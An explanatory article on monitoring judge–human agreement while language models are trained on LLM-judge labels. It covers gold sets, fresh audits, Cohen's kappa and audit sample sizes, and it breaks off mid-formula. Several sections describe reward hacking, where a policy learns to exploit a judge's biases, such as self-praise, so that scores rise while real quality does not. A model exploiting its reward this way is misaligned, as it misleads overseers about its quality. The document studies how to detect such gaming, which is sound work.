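# Tracking judge–human agreement across repeated rounds of AI training

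## How a judge-labelled training loop works

Tracking judge–human agreement means checking repeatedly, while a language model is being trained, whether the automatic judge grading its outputs still gives the verdicts people would give. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further on judgements of quality, such as which of two answers is better or whether a summary is acceptable. People supplied these judgements in the early work, but human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a second language model now supplies them for many tasks. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

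The saving brings a risk because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly. Where the judge and people disagree, scores can keep rising while people find the outputs no better, or worse. Developers can check for this in several ways. They can collect human labels once, keep those items out of training and run the judge on them every round (a fixed gold set). They can ask people to label some of the newest outputs (a fresh audit sample). They can also check whether people approve outputs with a given judge score as often as the score implies (calibration). The problems each check can detect depend on how the training loop works.

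### One round, step by step

The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model that grades its outputs. A round is one cycle of sampling outputs, labelling them with the judge and updating the policy. If training runs continuously, the interval between two saved checkpoints counts as a round.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) describes one round of training. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes several candidate responses to each. The program pairs candidates that answer the same prompt and selects some of the pairs, at random in the simplest version. The judge marks one response in each selected pair as preferred and the other as rejected. An update then changes the policy's weights, and the next round samples from the changed policy.

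The update in this case is direct preference optimization (DPO), which works on the pairs themselves. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability of a response under the policy, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model (usually the policy's starting point), σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula includes no human verdict, so if the judge ranks a pair wrongly, the same step makes the worse response more likely relative to the better one.

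A training round can be small. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a policy with 0.6 billion parameters generated 8 candidates for each of 32 prompts, yielding 382 usable pairs. The judge compared each pair twice, and its two verdicts agreed on 307 pairs. Of these, 240 were used for training and 67 were held out. The first update used 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes of GPU time. Dropping the inconsistent pairs removes some noise from the labels, but if the judge makes the same mistake both times, the wrong label stays in the data.

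Other loops are more selective about which responses they pair. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a common version, in which a preference model ranks all the candidates for a prompt and only the top and bottom ones form a pair. This gives a clear contrast, but it also makes the judge's largest overratings more likely to enter training, since an overrated response is more likely to rank first.

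Reinforcement learning replaces the pairs with a reward, a number for each output, and raises the probability of outputs with high rewards. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each output from 1 to 10, weighted each possible rating by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. Rewards can also come from comparisons. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, has the judge compare each candidate with every other candidate for the same problem and adds the average result to a separate reward for a correct final answer.

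Whatever the format, developers can track the judge score, which is the average score or acceptance rate that the judge gives the current policy's outputs.

### Frozen judges, retrained judges and self-judging policies

A frozen judge stays the same throughout training, so apart from random variation in its answers, it gives an output the same verdict in round ten as in round one. Any lasting change in the judge score therefore comes from the policy.

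Some training loops retrain the judge as well as the policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives the usual sequence for a loop with human labels: train a reward model on human preferences, update the policy to maximise its reward, then sample new pairs from the updated policy and have people label them for the next reward model. The new labels correct some of the judge's mistakes, but retraining also means that scores from different rounds come from different judges.

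In a third arrangement, the policy judges its own outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes replacing conventional reward models with the policy itself on tasks that are hard to verify. The policy grades outputs against rubrics (lists of criteria for a prompt), and reinforcement learning trains its judging and writing together. The developers say this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar loop in which Kimi K2 ranks its own outputs against rubrics, while training keeps updating its judging ability on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The developers expect this to improve its judgement of creative writing and other subjective work too. That is plausible, but checkable tasks cannot test it directly, because subjective work has no checkable answers.

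Some loops fall in between. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy's starting model as its judge, so the two models are identical at first and diverge as the policy trains.

Freezing the judge does not correct its mistakes. *RLVP* (2026) tested a judge that was the same model as the policy and was used to spot rule violations. The judge caught every violation that a programmed rule caught, but it failed as a training reward. A frozen copy failed in the same way, and the researchers traced the cause to a false-alarm rate of about 6% rather than to changes in the judge during training.

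### How the problem came to light

Researchers saw early on that a judge could stop agreeing with people during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Paid labellers picked the best of four outputs, and the researchers used these picks to train a reward model, which served as the judge. They reasoned that a reward model trained only on the starting policy's outputs would later have to score text quite unlike its training data. So they kept sending the current policy's outputs to the labellers and retrained the reward model 19 more times over a run. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from its starting point, partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was still valid.

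Labellers preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on labels of the starting policy's outputs. The preference rate is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table. The two methods performed about equally on the style tasks. The summarising policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these copies even to reference summaries written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The researchers agreed with the labellers' choice among four summaries only 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They often discovered lapses in label quality only after a run had ended. For future work, they proposed training in batches, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains and then collecting new labels on the new policy's outputs.

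*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a training loop that Anthropic ran roughly weekly. Crowdworkers compared outputs from the latest policies, and the team combined these comparisons with the old ones to train new preference models (their term for reward models) and new policies. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose training data included outputs from later models.

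The same work includes an early measurement of agreement across successive kinds of output. The final preference model matched the human choice on 74% of held-out comparisons of outputs from the earliest models, 70% for outputs that an earlier preference model had picked as the best of several, and 67% for outputs of the policies trained in the weekly loop. Bai and colleagues took the decline to mean that good outputs are harder to tell apart. They also found that crowdworkers' ratings of the policies rose during training but did not match what the preference models predicted.

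Lee and colleagues at Google wrote that a reward model trained on the first policy's outputs goes "stale" as the policy changes. Periodic retraining would help but takes time, so they proposed having an off-the-shelf language model score outputs directly during training, with no reward model. In summarisation, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to its starting point 74% of the time, against 68% for a policy trained with a reward model built on labels from a judge of the same size.

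Direct scoring removes the need for retraining but leaves the judge's errors in place. Lee and colleagues tested their judges on pairs of summaries where human annotators had been confident in their choice. The largest model matched the human choice 78% of the time, and the small model later used for direct scoring matched it 62.7% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide to the reward's accuracy, because the test compared pairs while direct scoring rates single outputs. Training with the small model still produced a policy that people liked better, so an imperfect judge can evidently be useful for training. A win rate at the end of one run does not show how long that benefit lasts under further training, and Lee and colleagues warned that the judge's biases could pass to the policy and grow there.

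### Why the judge score cannot expose the judge's errors

Take human verdicts as the standard and suppose that each output is either good or bad. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts as good. Its false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Agreement is the share of all items on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. If people would approve a share q of the policy's outputs, then

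judge score = q × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − q) × false-positive rate

The loop reports only the left-hand side. An invented example shows how two very different rounds can produce the same number.

| Case | Humans approve | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Judge score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting round | 50% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Later round, outputs improve | 75% | 10% | 30% | 75% | 85% |
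| Later round, outputs do not improve | 50% | 10% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

The judge score has risen from 60% to 75% in both later rounds, so only human labels can distinguish them. A frozen judge can also end up in the last row if the policy drifts towards the kinds of bad output that the judge overrates (judge exploitation).

Oh and colleagues saw something close to this pattern. When the judge was DeBERTa, a small, weak model, policies often won more than 90% of its comparisons against their starting point, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. With a much stronger judge, win rates stayed around 50 to 60%. This is indirect evidence about judge–human agreement, because the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning rather than human preference. The size of the drop in accuracy also varied widely between repeated runs.

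Asking the judge again does not help much either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that one small judge, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But its verdicts also depended heavily on the order in which responses were presented. Responses in one of the two positions won about 69% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge.

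A second judge can expose some errors. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one to train policies and the other only to score them. The two scores stayed close early in training and then diverged, with the training judge's score higher. But two models trained on similar data can miss the same errors. Bai and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive and thought it more rigorous to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training.

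### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is when most outputs are good. Suppose people approve 180 of 200 outputs, the judge also approves 180, and the two agree on 170, or 85%. The 30 disagreements must split evenly, so the judge accepts 15 of the 20 bad outputs and rejects 15 of the 180 good ones. Its false-negative rate is about 8%, but its false-positive rate is 75%, which makes it nearly useless for catching bad outputs.

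Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each approve 90% of items at random would both approve 81% of them and both reject 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If observed agreement is 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

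Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are good, which matters when a policy improves from round to round. The judge in the table's first row, with error rates of 10% and 30%, has a kappa of 0.60 when people approve half the outputs and 0.47 when they approve 90%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's J for this reason. J is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts minus the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and it does not depend on the mix. For this judge it is 0.60 in both cases. The error rates can still change if the policy starts to produce a different kind of bad output.

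Norman and colleagues measured how far kappa and raw agreement differ, using 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairwise comparisons with verdicts from human experts, raw agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points lower than raw agreement for every judge.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that seems to explain only part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first response better, second better, or a tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, the best judge's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77, but they report 0.511. This is probably because their raw agreement excludes items that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them, so handling ties badly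 lowers only a judge's kappa. On RewardBench, where every item has one preferred and one rejected response, the average gap was about 10 points, roughly what the kappa formula gives for two equally likely options.

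## What a change in agreement can mean

Suppose a judge agreed with people on 83% of outputs in the first round of training and on only 65% some rounds later. The judge may have changed, or the policy may have moved towards outputs that the judge gets wrong. The outputs may also have become so similar in quality that people no longer agree with each other about them, in which case nothing is wrong with the judge. Each of these could produce the same drop, so finding the cause takes some theory and a few more measurements.

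### Agreement as a sum over types of output

Sort the policy's outputs into types, for example plain answers and answers that are persuasive but wrong. Agreement in round t is then a weighted sum:

agreement(t) = Σₖ shareₖ(t) × agreementₖ(t)

Here shareₖ(t) is the fraction of round-t outputs that belong to type k, and agreementₖ(t) is how often the judge's verdict matches the human one on that type. The policy determines the shares. If people's standards don't change and each type is narrow enough that its outputs are about equally hard to judge, the judge determines the agreement within each type.

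Take a judge that agrees with people on 85% of plain answers and 45% of persuasive but wrong ones. The persuasive ones make up 5% of outputs in round 0, and training pushes them up to 50%:

round 0: 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 45% = 83%

later round: 0.50 × 85% + 0.50 × 45% = 65%

The judge would still give each output the same verdict as before. If the developers labelled a random sample of outputs in round 0 and kept it as their fixed gold set, that set would still have its old 95-to-5 mix, and agreement on it would still be 83%.

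A shift of this size is plausible. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against a judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups, after 68 to 478 training steps. In five of those six, exploitation then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Exploitation could therefore become widespread between audits held every few hundred steps.

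The change in agreement since round 0 splits exactly into two sums:

change = Σₖ [shareₖ(t) − shareₖ(0)] × agreementₖ(0) + Σₖ shareₖ(t) × [agreementₖ(t) − agreementₖ(0)]

The first sum is how much the new mix of outputs would change agreement if the judge stayed the same. The second is how much changes in the judge affect agreement on the new mix. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of split in 1955 to compare averages between groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to prediction models that do worse in a new setting. In the example above, the first sum is −18 points and the second is zero.

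The mix of outputs and the judge can change at the same time. Suppose the developers also give the judge a new prompt, and its agreement on plain answers drops from 85% to 75%. Agreement on fresh outputs is now 60%. By the formula, 18 points of the fall come from the change in mix and 5 from the change in the judge. But agreement on the fixed gold set falls by 9.5 points, because plain answers still make up 95% of it. The fixed set shows that the judge has changed, but it overstates how much this lowered agreement on current outputs.

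Averages can also hide a serious failure on a rare type of output. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The difference is small, but the model may be much worse for one group of patients. Their method therefore tests whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance in any group above a minimum size. Training adds a reason to look for such groups, because a rare type can become common. If agreement falls from 85% to 45% on a type that makes up 5% of outputs, overall agreement falls by only 2 points, but the same fault lowers it by 20 points once the policy has learned to produce that type half the time.

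### What a fixed gold set can detect

Re-judging the gold set every round keeps the items and their human labels constant, so only a change in the judge or random variation in its answers can change the result. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proves a version of this for judges that monitor AI products in use and that their providers may update without notice. The method sets aside human-labelled items, has the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals, and accumulates evidence that the average gap between judge and human scores has changed. A change in the product doesn't affect those items, so if only the product has changed, any report that the judge changed is a false alarm. The method caps the chance of such a false alarm at a level set in advance (10% in the experiments). When nothing had changed, a standard significance test rerun after every new score raised a false alarm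 in 75% of runs on assistant responses.

Li tested the method on two real judge changes. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made most scores slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on average on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 gold items, the method detected the swap in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the swap in 4 of 60 runs on each. The second change was a prompt telling the original judge to score more strictly. The method correctly identified a judge change in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in every run on summaries.

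The average gap can hide changes in individual scores, though. After the swap to Flash, scores for the correctness of assistant responses moved by less than 0.01 on average, yet the old and new judges gave the same score on only 70% of items. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so counting how many individual verdicts match the human ones is also worthwhile. Li notes that the human labels become outdated if people's idea of a good answer changes, and that a method that pools all topics may miss a judge that has changed on only one of them, such as code.

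The gold set is a clean test of the judge because its items stay fixed, but for the same reason it can't detect a policy exploiting the judge. Li's full system also monitors the judge's scores on new outputs for drops. When a policy exploits a frozen judge, however, those scores rise and the results on the gold items don't change, so neither part of the system would raise an alarm except by chance.

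### Why policy shift needs fresh labels

Reweighting the old labels instead of paying for new ones requires a reliable count of each type of answer among the current outputs and enough examples of each type in the gold set. In the worked example, anyone who knew that persuasive but wrong answers now made up half of all outputs could use the 45% from the gold set to calculate the 65% without new labels. But a program that could count such answers reliably would itself have been a better judge. The gold set also has few of them, since 5% of 200 items is only 10 answers.

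Types of output that did not exist in round 0 are harder still to account for. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that one can compare old and new data only on the kinds of case that both contain. They therefore split a drop in performance into three parts: more of the hard cases that were already common, a changed relation between cases and correct answers, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent before. In their running example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia falls from 70% accuracy to 61% when it is used in Maryland. If Maryland has demographic groups that hardly exist in West Virginia, reweighting the West Virginia data cannot show how the model does on them, so someone has to survey people in Maryland.

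Cai and colleagues find the overlap by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and treating the cases it cannot place confidently as shared. Developers could do the same with round-0 and current outputs. The more easily a classifier separates them, the less developers can learn about the current policy from the gold set.

Statistical correction runs into a similar limit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's error rates on human-labelled items and use them to work back from the judge score to the true share of good outputs:

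share of good outputs = (judge score − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

The correction works even if the share of good outputs differs between the gold set and the current round. In the paper's simulations, that share ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set while staying at 50% in the test data. The corrected estimate remained unbiased, while three other estimators that also used human labels did not.

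But the formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on the new outputs. In the earlier example, the false-positive rate had doubled, and the judge score rose to 75% while people still approved only half the outputs. With the starting round's error rates of 10% and 30%, the formula gives (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 75%, the same as the uncorrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when length, style or type of prompt affects the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, but this helps only with the features used to define the groups.

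In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues for fresh labels in a neighbouring field, the evaluation of search and question-answering systems. Many of these systems now contain the same kind of judge that evaluates them, so their outputs drift towards what the judge rates highly. Agreement with human assessors on older systems is then no longer good evidence that the judge is reliable on newer ones, so Dietz wants humans to assess current systems in every evaluation cycle. The paper is a short position piece without new experiments, but its argument seems to apply even more directly to a training loop, where the judge's verdict is itself the training signal.

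The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a practical version for a recommendation system. At each major version update, experts label recent outputs. The developers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts and fine-tune the judge if agreement has fallen substantially. Exploitation that starts between updates can go unnoticed until the next one. After retraining the judge, the developers again need a fixed set to find out what the retraining changed.

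### When outputs become too close to call

Agreement on fresh outputs can fall without any exploitation. One possible cause is a judge that is too strict. If it rejects 30% of good outputs and accepts 10% of bad ones, agreement falls from 80% to 75% as the policy improves from half good outputs to three quarters. Calculating the two error rates separately on the fresh sample shows that neither has changed.

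Near-ties are the main rival explanation. As a policy improves, its answers to the same prompt may become nearly equal in quality, leaving people little basis for choosing between them. Bai and colleagues interpreted their preference model's falling accuracy this way.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a person picks the better response in 95% of clear pairs and the judge does so in 89%, and their mistakes are independent. On near-ties, both might as well toss a coin. Judge and person agree when they are both right or both wrong:

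clear pairs: 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.11 = 85%

near-ties: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%

If near-ties grow from 6% to 57% of all pairs, agreement falls from 83% to 65% even though the judge is as good as before. Persuasive but wrong answers caused the same fall earlier. With this many near-ties, even a judge that made no mistakes on clear pairs would agree with people only 69% of the time.

A second human label on each pair distinguishes between the two explanations. Two people agree on about 90% of clear pairs (0.95² + 0.05²) and on 50% of near-ties, so human–human agreement falls from 88% to 67% as near-ties become more common. If the cause is persuasive but wrong answers that people recognise as wrong, the two labellers keep agreeing about 90% of the time. *PROBE* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which two annotators disagreed on one of 208 items while the judge's agreement with them was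 near chance. *PromptOps* (2026) therefore recommends interpreting a judge's agreement relative to human–human agreement when that figure is available.

However, judge–human agreement can exceed human–human agreement. If each labeller is right 80% of the time, two labellers agree on 68% of pairs, but a flawless judge agrees with each of them on 80%. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing scientific figures, the judge matched individual annotators more often than two annotators matched each other. A judge that only equals the human–human figure may be no more accurate than a single labeller.

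There is good evidence that human–human and judge–human agreement are both lower when the systems being compared are close in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts compare research reports written by six AI systems, several of them similar in quality. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge matched an expert on 51.6%. Both figures were substantially higher when the comparison covered only three systems of clearly different quality. The figures also depend heavily on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other did not, and giving half credit for those cases raised human–human agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. A team that changes its rule for ties halfway through training could therefore produce a large apparent trend by accident.

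*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people declare more ties when the two models they are comparing are closer in quality, so a rising share of ties is another sign of near-ties. That sign is lost if tied pairs are dropped before agreement is calculated. It also helps to ask people how strong their preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people judged the same comparisons again after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" but only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better".

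Repeating the judge's comparisons can also give a hint about what a change in agreement means, and it takes no human time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges often reversed their verdicts when they repeated comparisons between responses they had scored nearly equally. But repetition cannot replace the second human label, because a judge can be consistently wrong about persuasive answers.

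Annotators can also split evenly over two very different answers, so low human–human agreement does not always mean near-ties. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced many disagreements between annotators to length, format, personal taste and whether a refusal was appropriate. Weak preferences on both sides suggest a near-tie, while strong preferences in opposite directions suggest divided taste. When taste is divided, no single verdict will satisfy everyone, and the developers have to decide whose preferences to train for.

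Sometimes the judge struggles to separate outputs that people still see as clearly different. Dietz notes that a judge can distinguish outputs only on dimensions it recognises as relevant. Once every output passes all of the judge's checks, its scores bunch together. Human–human agreement stays high in this case, so the limitation is in the judge.

### Reading four signals together

The table combines the judge score with three kinds of agreement. Human–human agreement is the agreement between two people who label the same items in the fresh audit sample. "Falls" and "rises" mean changes too large to be sampling error, which depends on the number of labels.

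| Judge score | Fixed-set agreement | Fresh-sample agreement | Human–human agreement | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Steady | Steady | Real improvement, or errors that judge and labellers share |
| Rises | Steady | Falls | Steady | Judge exploitation |
| Levels off near the maximum | Steady | Falls | Steady | The judge can no longer tell good outputs from better ones |
| Rises or levels off | Steady | Falls | Falls | Near-ties, or outputs on which tastes differ |
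| Jumps up or down | Falls | Falls | Steady | Judge change |
| Rises | Falls | Falls much further | Steady | Judge change and exploitation together |
| Rises or jumps | Rises or holds steady | Falls | Steady | Gold set leaked into judge training |

When gold items leak into a judge's training data, the results are easy to mistake for the policy exploiting the judge. Suppose the developers retrain the judge and accidentally include half of the gold items in its training data. The judge now gets all of those right, but its agreement on unfamiliar outputs of the same kind has dropped from 83% to 74%. Its agreement on the gold set is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 74% = 87%, so the developers would conclude that the judge had improved and blame the policy for the poor results on fresh outputs. A team that never retrains its judge can still have this problem when it switches to a newer model because, as Dietz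 warns, validation data may leak into the training data of language models.

Teams can check whether a drop in agreement comes from the judge by running the current judge on last round's human-labelled audit sample. The items and labels are the same as before, so clearly lower agreement suggests that the judge has become worse. Each audit sample can serve as a new fixed set this way as long as nobody has trained the judge on it, so teams that retrain on audit labels would need to hold some back.

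A change in how labellers judge outputs can also look like exploitation. If new instructions make this round's labellers stricter, judge–human agreement on fresh outputs may fall even though the labellers still agree with one another. Agreement on the gold set stays the same because its labels predate the new instructions. Mixing some unmarked gold items into the fresh sample reveals the change, because the new labels for those items will no longer match the old ones.

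None of the four signals reveals an error that the judge and the labellers share. People can also fall for persuasive answers. If the labellers accept the same wrong answers as the judge, agreement on those answers might be 85% instead of 45%. Agreement in the fresh sample would be 85% however many of those wrong answers the policy wrote, and the labellers would also agree with each other.

There is some evidence that judges agree more with less specialised readers. Hwang and colleagues found that the judge matched experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were in or near the experts' fields, but on only 57.3% when the experts had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew intimately. These results are suggestive at best, because they rest on only 60 and 75 pairs and the questions differed. Still, they are a reason to collect a few labels from specialists,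 or from people with time to check the facts, which could expose a shared error that more labels from the same people would repeat.

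## How many human labels an audit needs

Human labels are the main cost of auditing fresh outputs, so developers want the smallest sample that would still reveal a drop in agreement. The number they need depends on how large a drop they want to catch and how often they test for one. They first have to decide which outputs to send to the labellers.

### Which outputs to label

A random sample of the policy's outputs gives a fair estimate of overall agreement, but that figure can hide the errors that matter most in training. Suppose only 10% of outputs are good, as can happen on hard tasks, and the judge is wrong about 10% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones. For 1,000 outputs, that gives:

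| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good outputs | 90 | 10 |
| 900 bad outputs | 90 | 810 |

Suppose 10% of outputs are good, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the good outputs and 90% of the bad ones. Its agreement with human labels is 90%, yet half of the outputs it rewards are bad. If half of all outputs were good, the same judge would still have 90% agreement, but only 10% of the outputs it rewarded would be bad.

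The quality of the rewarded outputs therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. For example, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared a small and a large judge of computer programs, each used to train its own policy. The programs that the small judge accepted were correct less often than those the large judge accepted. The small judge may have made more errors, or its policy may have written fewer correct programs.

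Errors can also be more common among the outputs that training favours. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used flawed automatic rewards to train models that answer questions about images. A much larger model checked which outputs exploited the reward. In several set-ups, outputs that earned a higher reward than the starting model's answer to the same question were exploitative more often than outputs overall. A random audit of those set-ups would have understated exploitation among the outputs that training favoured. The evidence is indirect because the larger model stood in for human labellers.

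When training compares answers to the same prompt, the audit should too. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all poor, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to one prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved.

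An audit that scores answers one at a time could also be misleading about a training loop that uses direct comparisons. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of Landesberg's comparisons. In a separate test on pairs, asking it directly which answer was better raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%.

Developers can track overall agreement with a sample drawn from all outputs. To estimate how much of the training signal is wrong, they can draw a second sample from the outputs or pairs that the update uses.

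### Reweighting a targeted sample

Suppose the policy writes 10,000 outputs with the mix in the table, so the judge accepts 1,800 and rejects 8,200. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 36 accepted outputs. The estimated share of bad outputs among them would be 50%, give or take 16 percentage points.

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and draws a set number from each. With 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs, the margin for the accepted ones shrinks to about 10 points. But the sample no longer has the same mix as the policy's outputs. Labellers would agree with the judge on about 50 of the accepted outputs and 99 of the rejected ones, which makes 74% overall. To recover the true figure, each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

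agreement = 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 98.8% = 90%

Equivalently, each labelled output is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. An accepted output had a 1-in-18 chance, so it stands for 18 outputs, while a rejected one stands for 82. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, compared with 4.2 for a random sample of 200. It is more precise because most disagreements are among the accepted outputs, and stratification labels more of those than random sampling would.

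*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) combines this weighting with the judge's scores for all outputs. The method predicts a human rating for every output from the judge's score, averages the predictions, and then corrects the average using the weighted prediction errors on the labelled outputs. Because the developers set each output's chance of being selected for labelling, the correction works even if the predictions are poor, though the margin of error is wider.

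Kim also gives a sample-size formula. Rearranged, it shows when n human labels, drawn from N outputs that the judge has scored, are as precise as n* human labels used alone:

1/n* = 1/N + (1 − R²) × (1/n − 1/N)

R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores predict. If R² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs, combining those scores with 65 human labels gives the same precision as 200 human labels alone. If R² is 0.1, it takes about 182 human labels to reach that precision. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that combining the two is worthwhile from an R² of about 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also accounts for the relative cost of human and judge labels. People need to label fewer outputs when the judge is cheaper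 and more accurate.

R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and it is unlikely to stay the same in a training loop. It will probably fall if the policy learns to exploit the judge. The audit's estimate then remains unbiased, but its margin of error grows, so a sample that was large enough in the first round may be too small when the developers need it.

Kim's method estimates how highly people rate the outputs. To estimate agreement the same way, an auditor must predict where the judge and people will disagree, and the judge's own score may not help much. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, make that prediction from the outputs of three cheaper judges. They send an item to a human more often when agreement is hard to predict, but every item has some chance of selection, so reweighting still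 works.

The savings from choosing outputs this way can be modest compared with sampling every group at the same rate. In one of Kim's examples, a good allocation needs 94 human ratings, while equal rates would need about 101 for the same precision, by Kim's formula. A bad allocation, which takes most of its ratings from the group where the judge already predicts human ratings well, needs 195. The largest saving over equal rates that Kim reports is 12.9%.

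### What AURA adds

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung et al., 2026) uses human labels to correct the judge's verdicts. Its method trains a small model to predict whether the judge and a human would prefer the same answer in each comparison. It then ranks the unlabelled comparisons and sends the top ones to people to label. A comparison ranks higher if the model's prediction is uncertain, if its label could change the model a lot, if it is unlike the comparisons people have already labelled, or if it resembles comparisons on which the judge seems to be right. After each batch, the method uses the new labels to update its estimates for similar comparisons.

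On coding questions judged by GPT-5.4, about 101 human labels raised the share of correct verdicts from 63.9% to 67.2%. Four standard classifiers trained on 590 labels all lowered it. With a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, about 279 labels raised the share from 53.7% to 77.7%, though results varied by almost ten points between runs. The best standard classifier reached 59.2% with 1,777 labels.

The choice of comparisons contributed only a small part of this gain. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, choosing them at random reduced the gain from 3.33 points to 2.80. With one part of the model left untrained, random choice did better than AURA's ranking. Spreading evidence to similar comparisons mattered far more, because without it the method made the verdicts about ten points less accurate.

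AURA could help repair labels before they enter training, but its human labels are a poor basis for estimating agreement. The method always takes the highest-ranked comparisons, so the rest have no chance of selection, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence. Developers who want both corrections and an agreement figure could spend part of the labelling budget on AURA's comparisons and the rest on a random sample.

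### The arithmetic of a drop in agreement

For a simple random sample, the 95% margin around an agreement rate p is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

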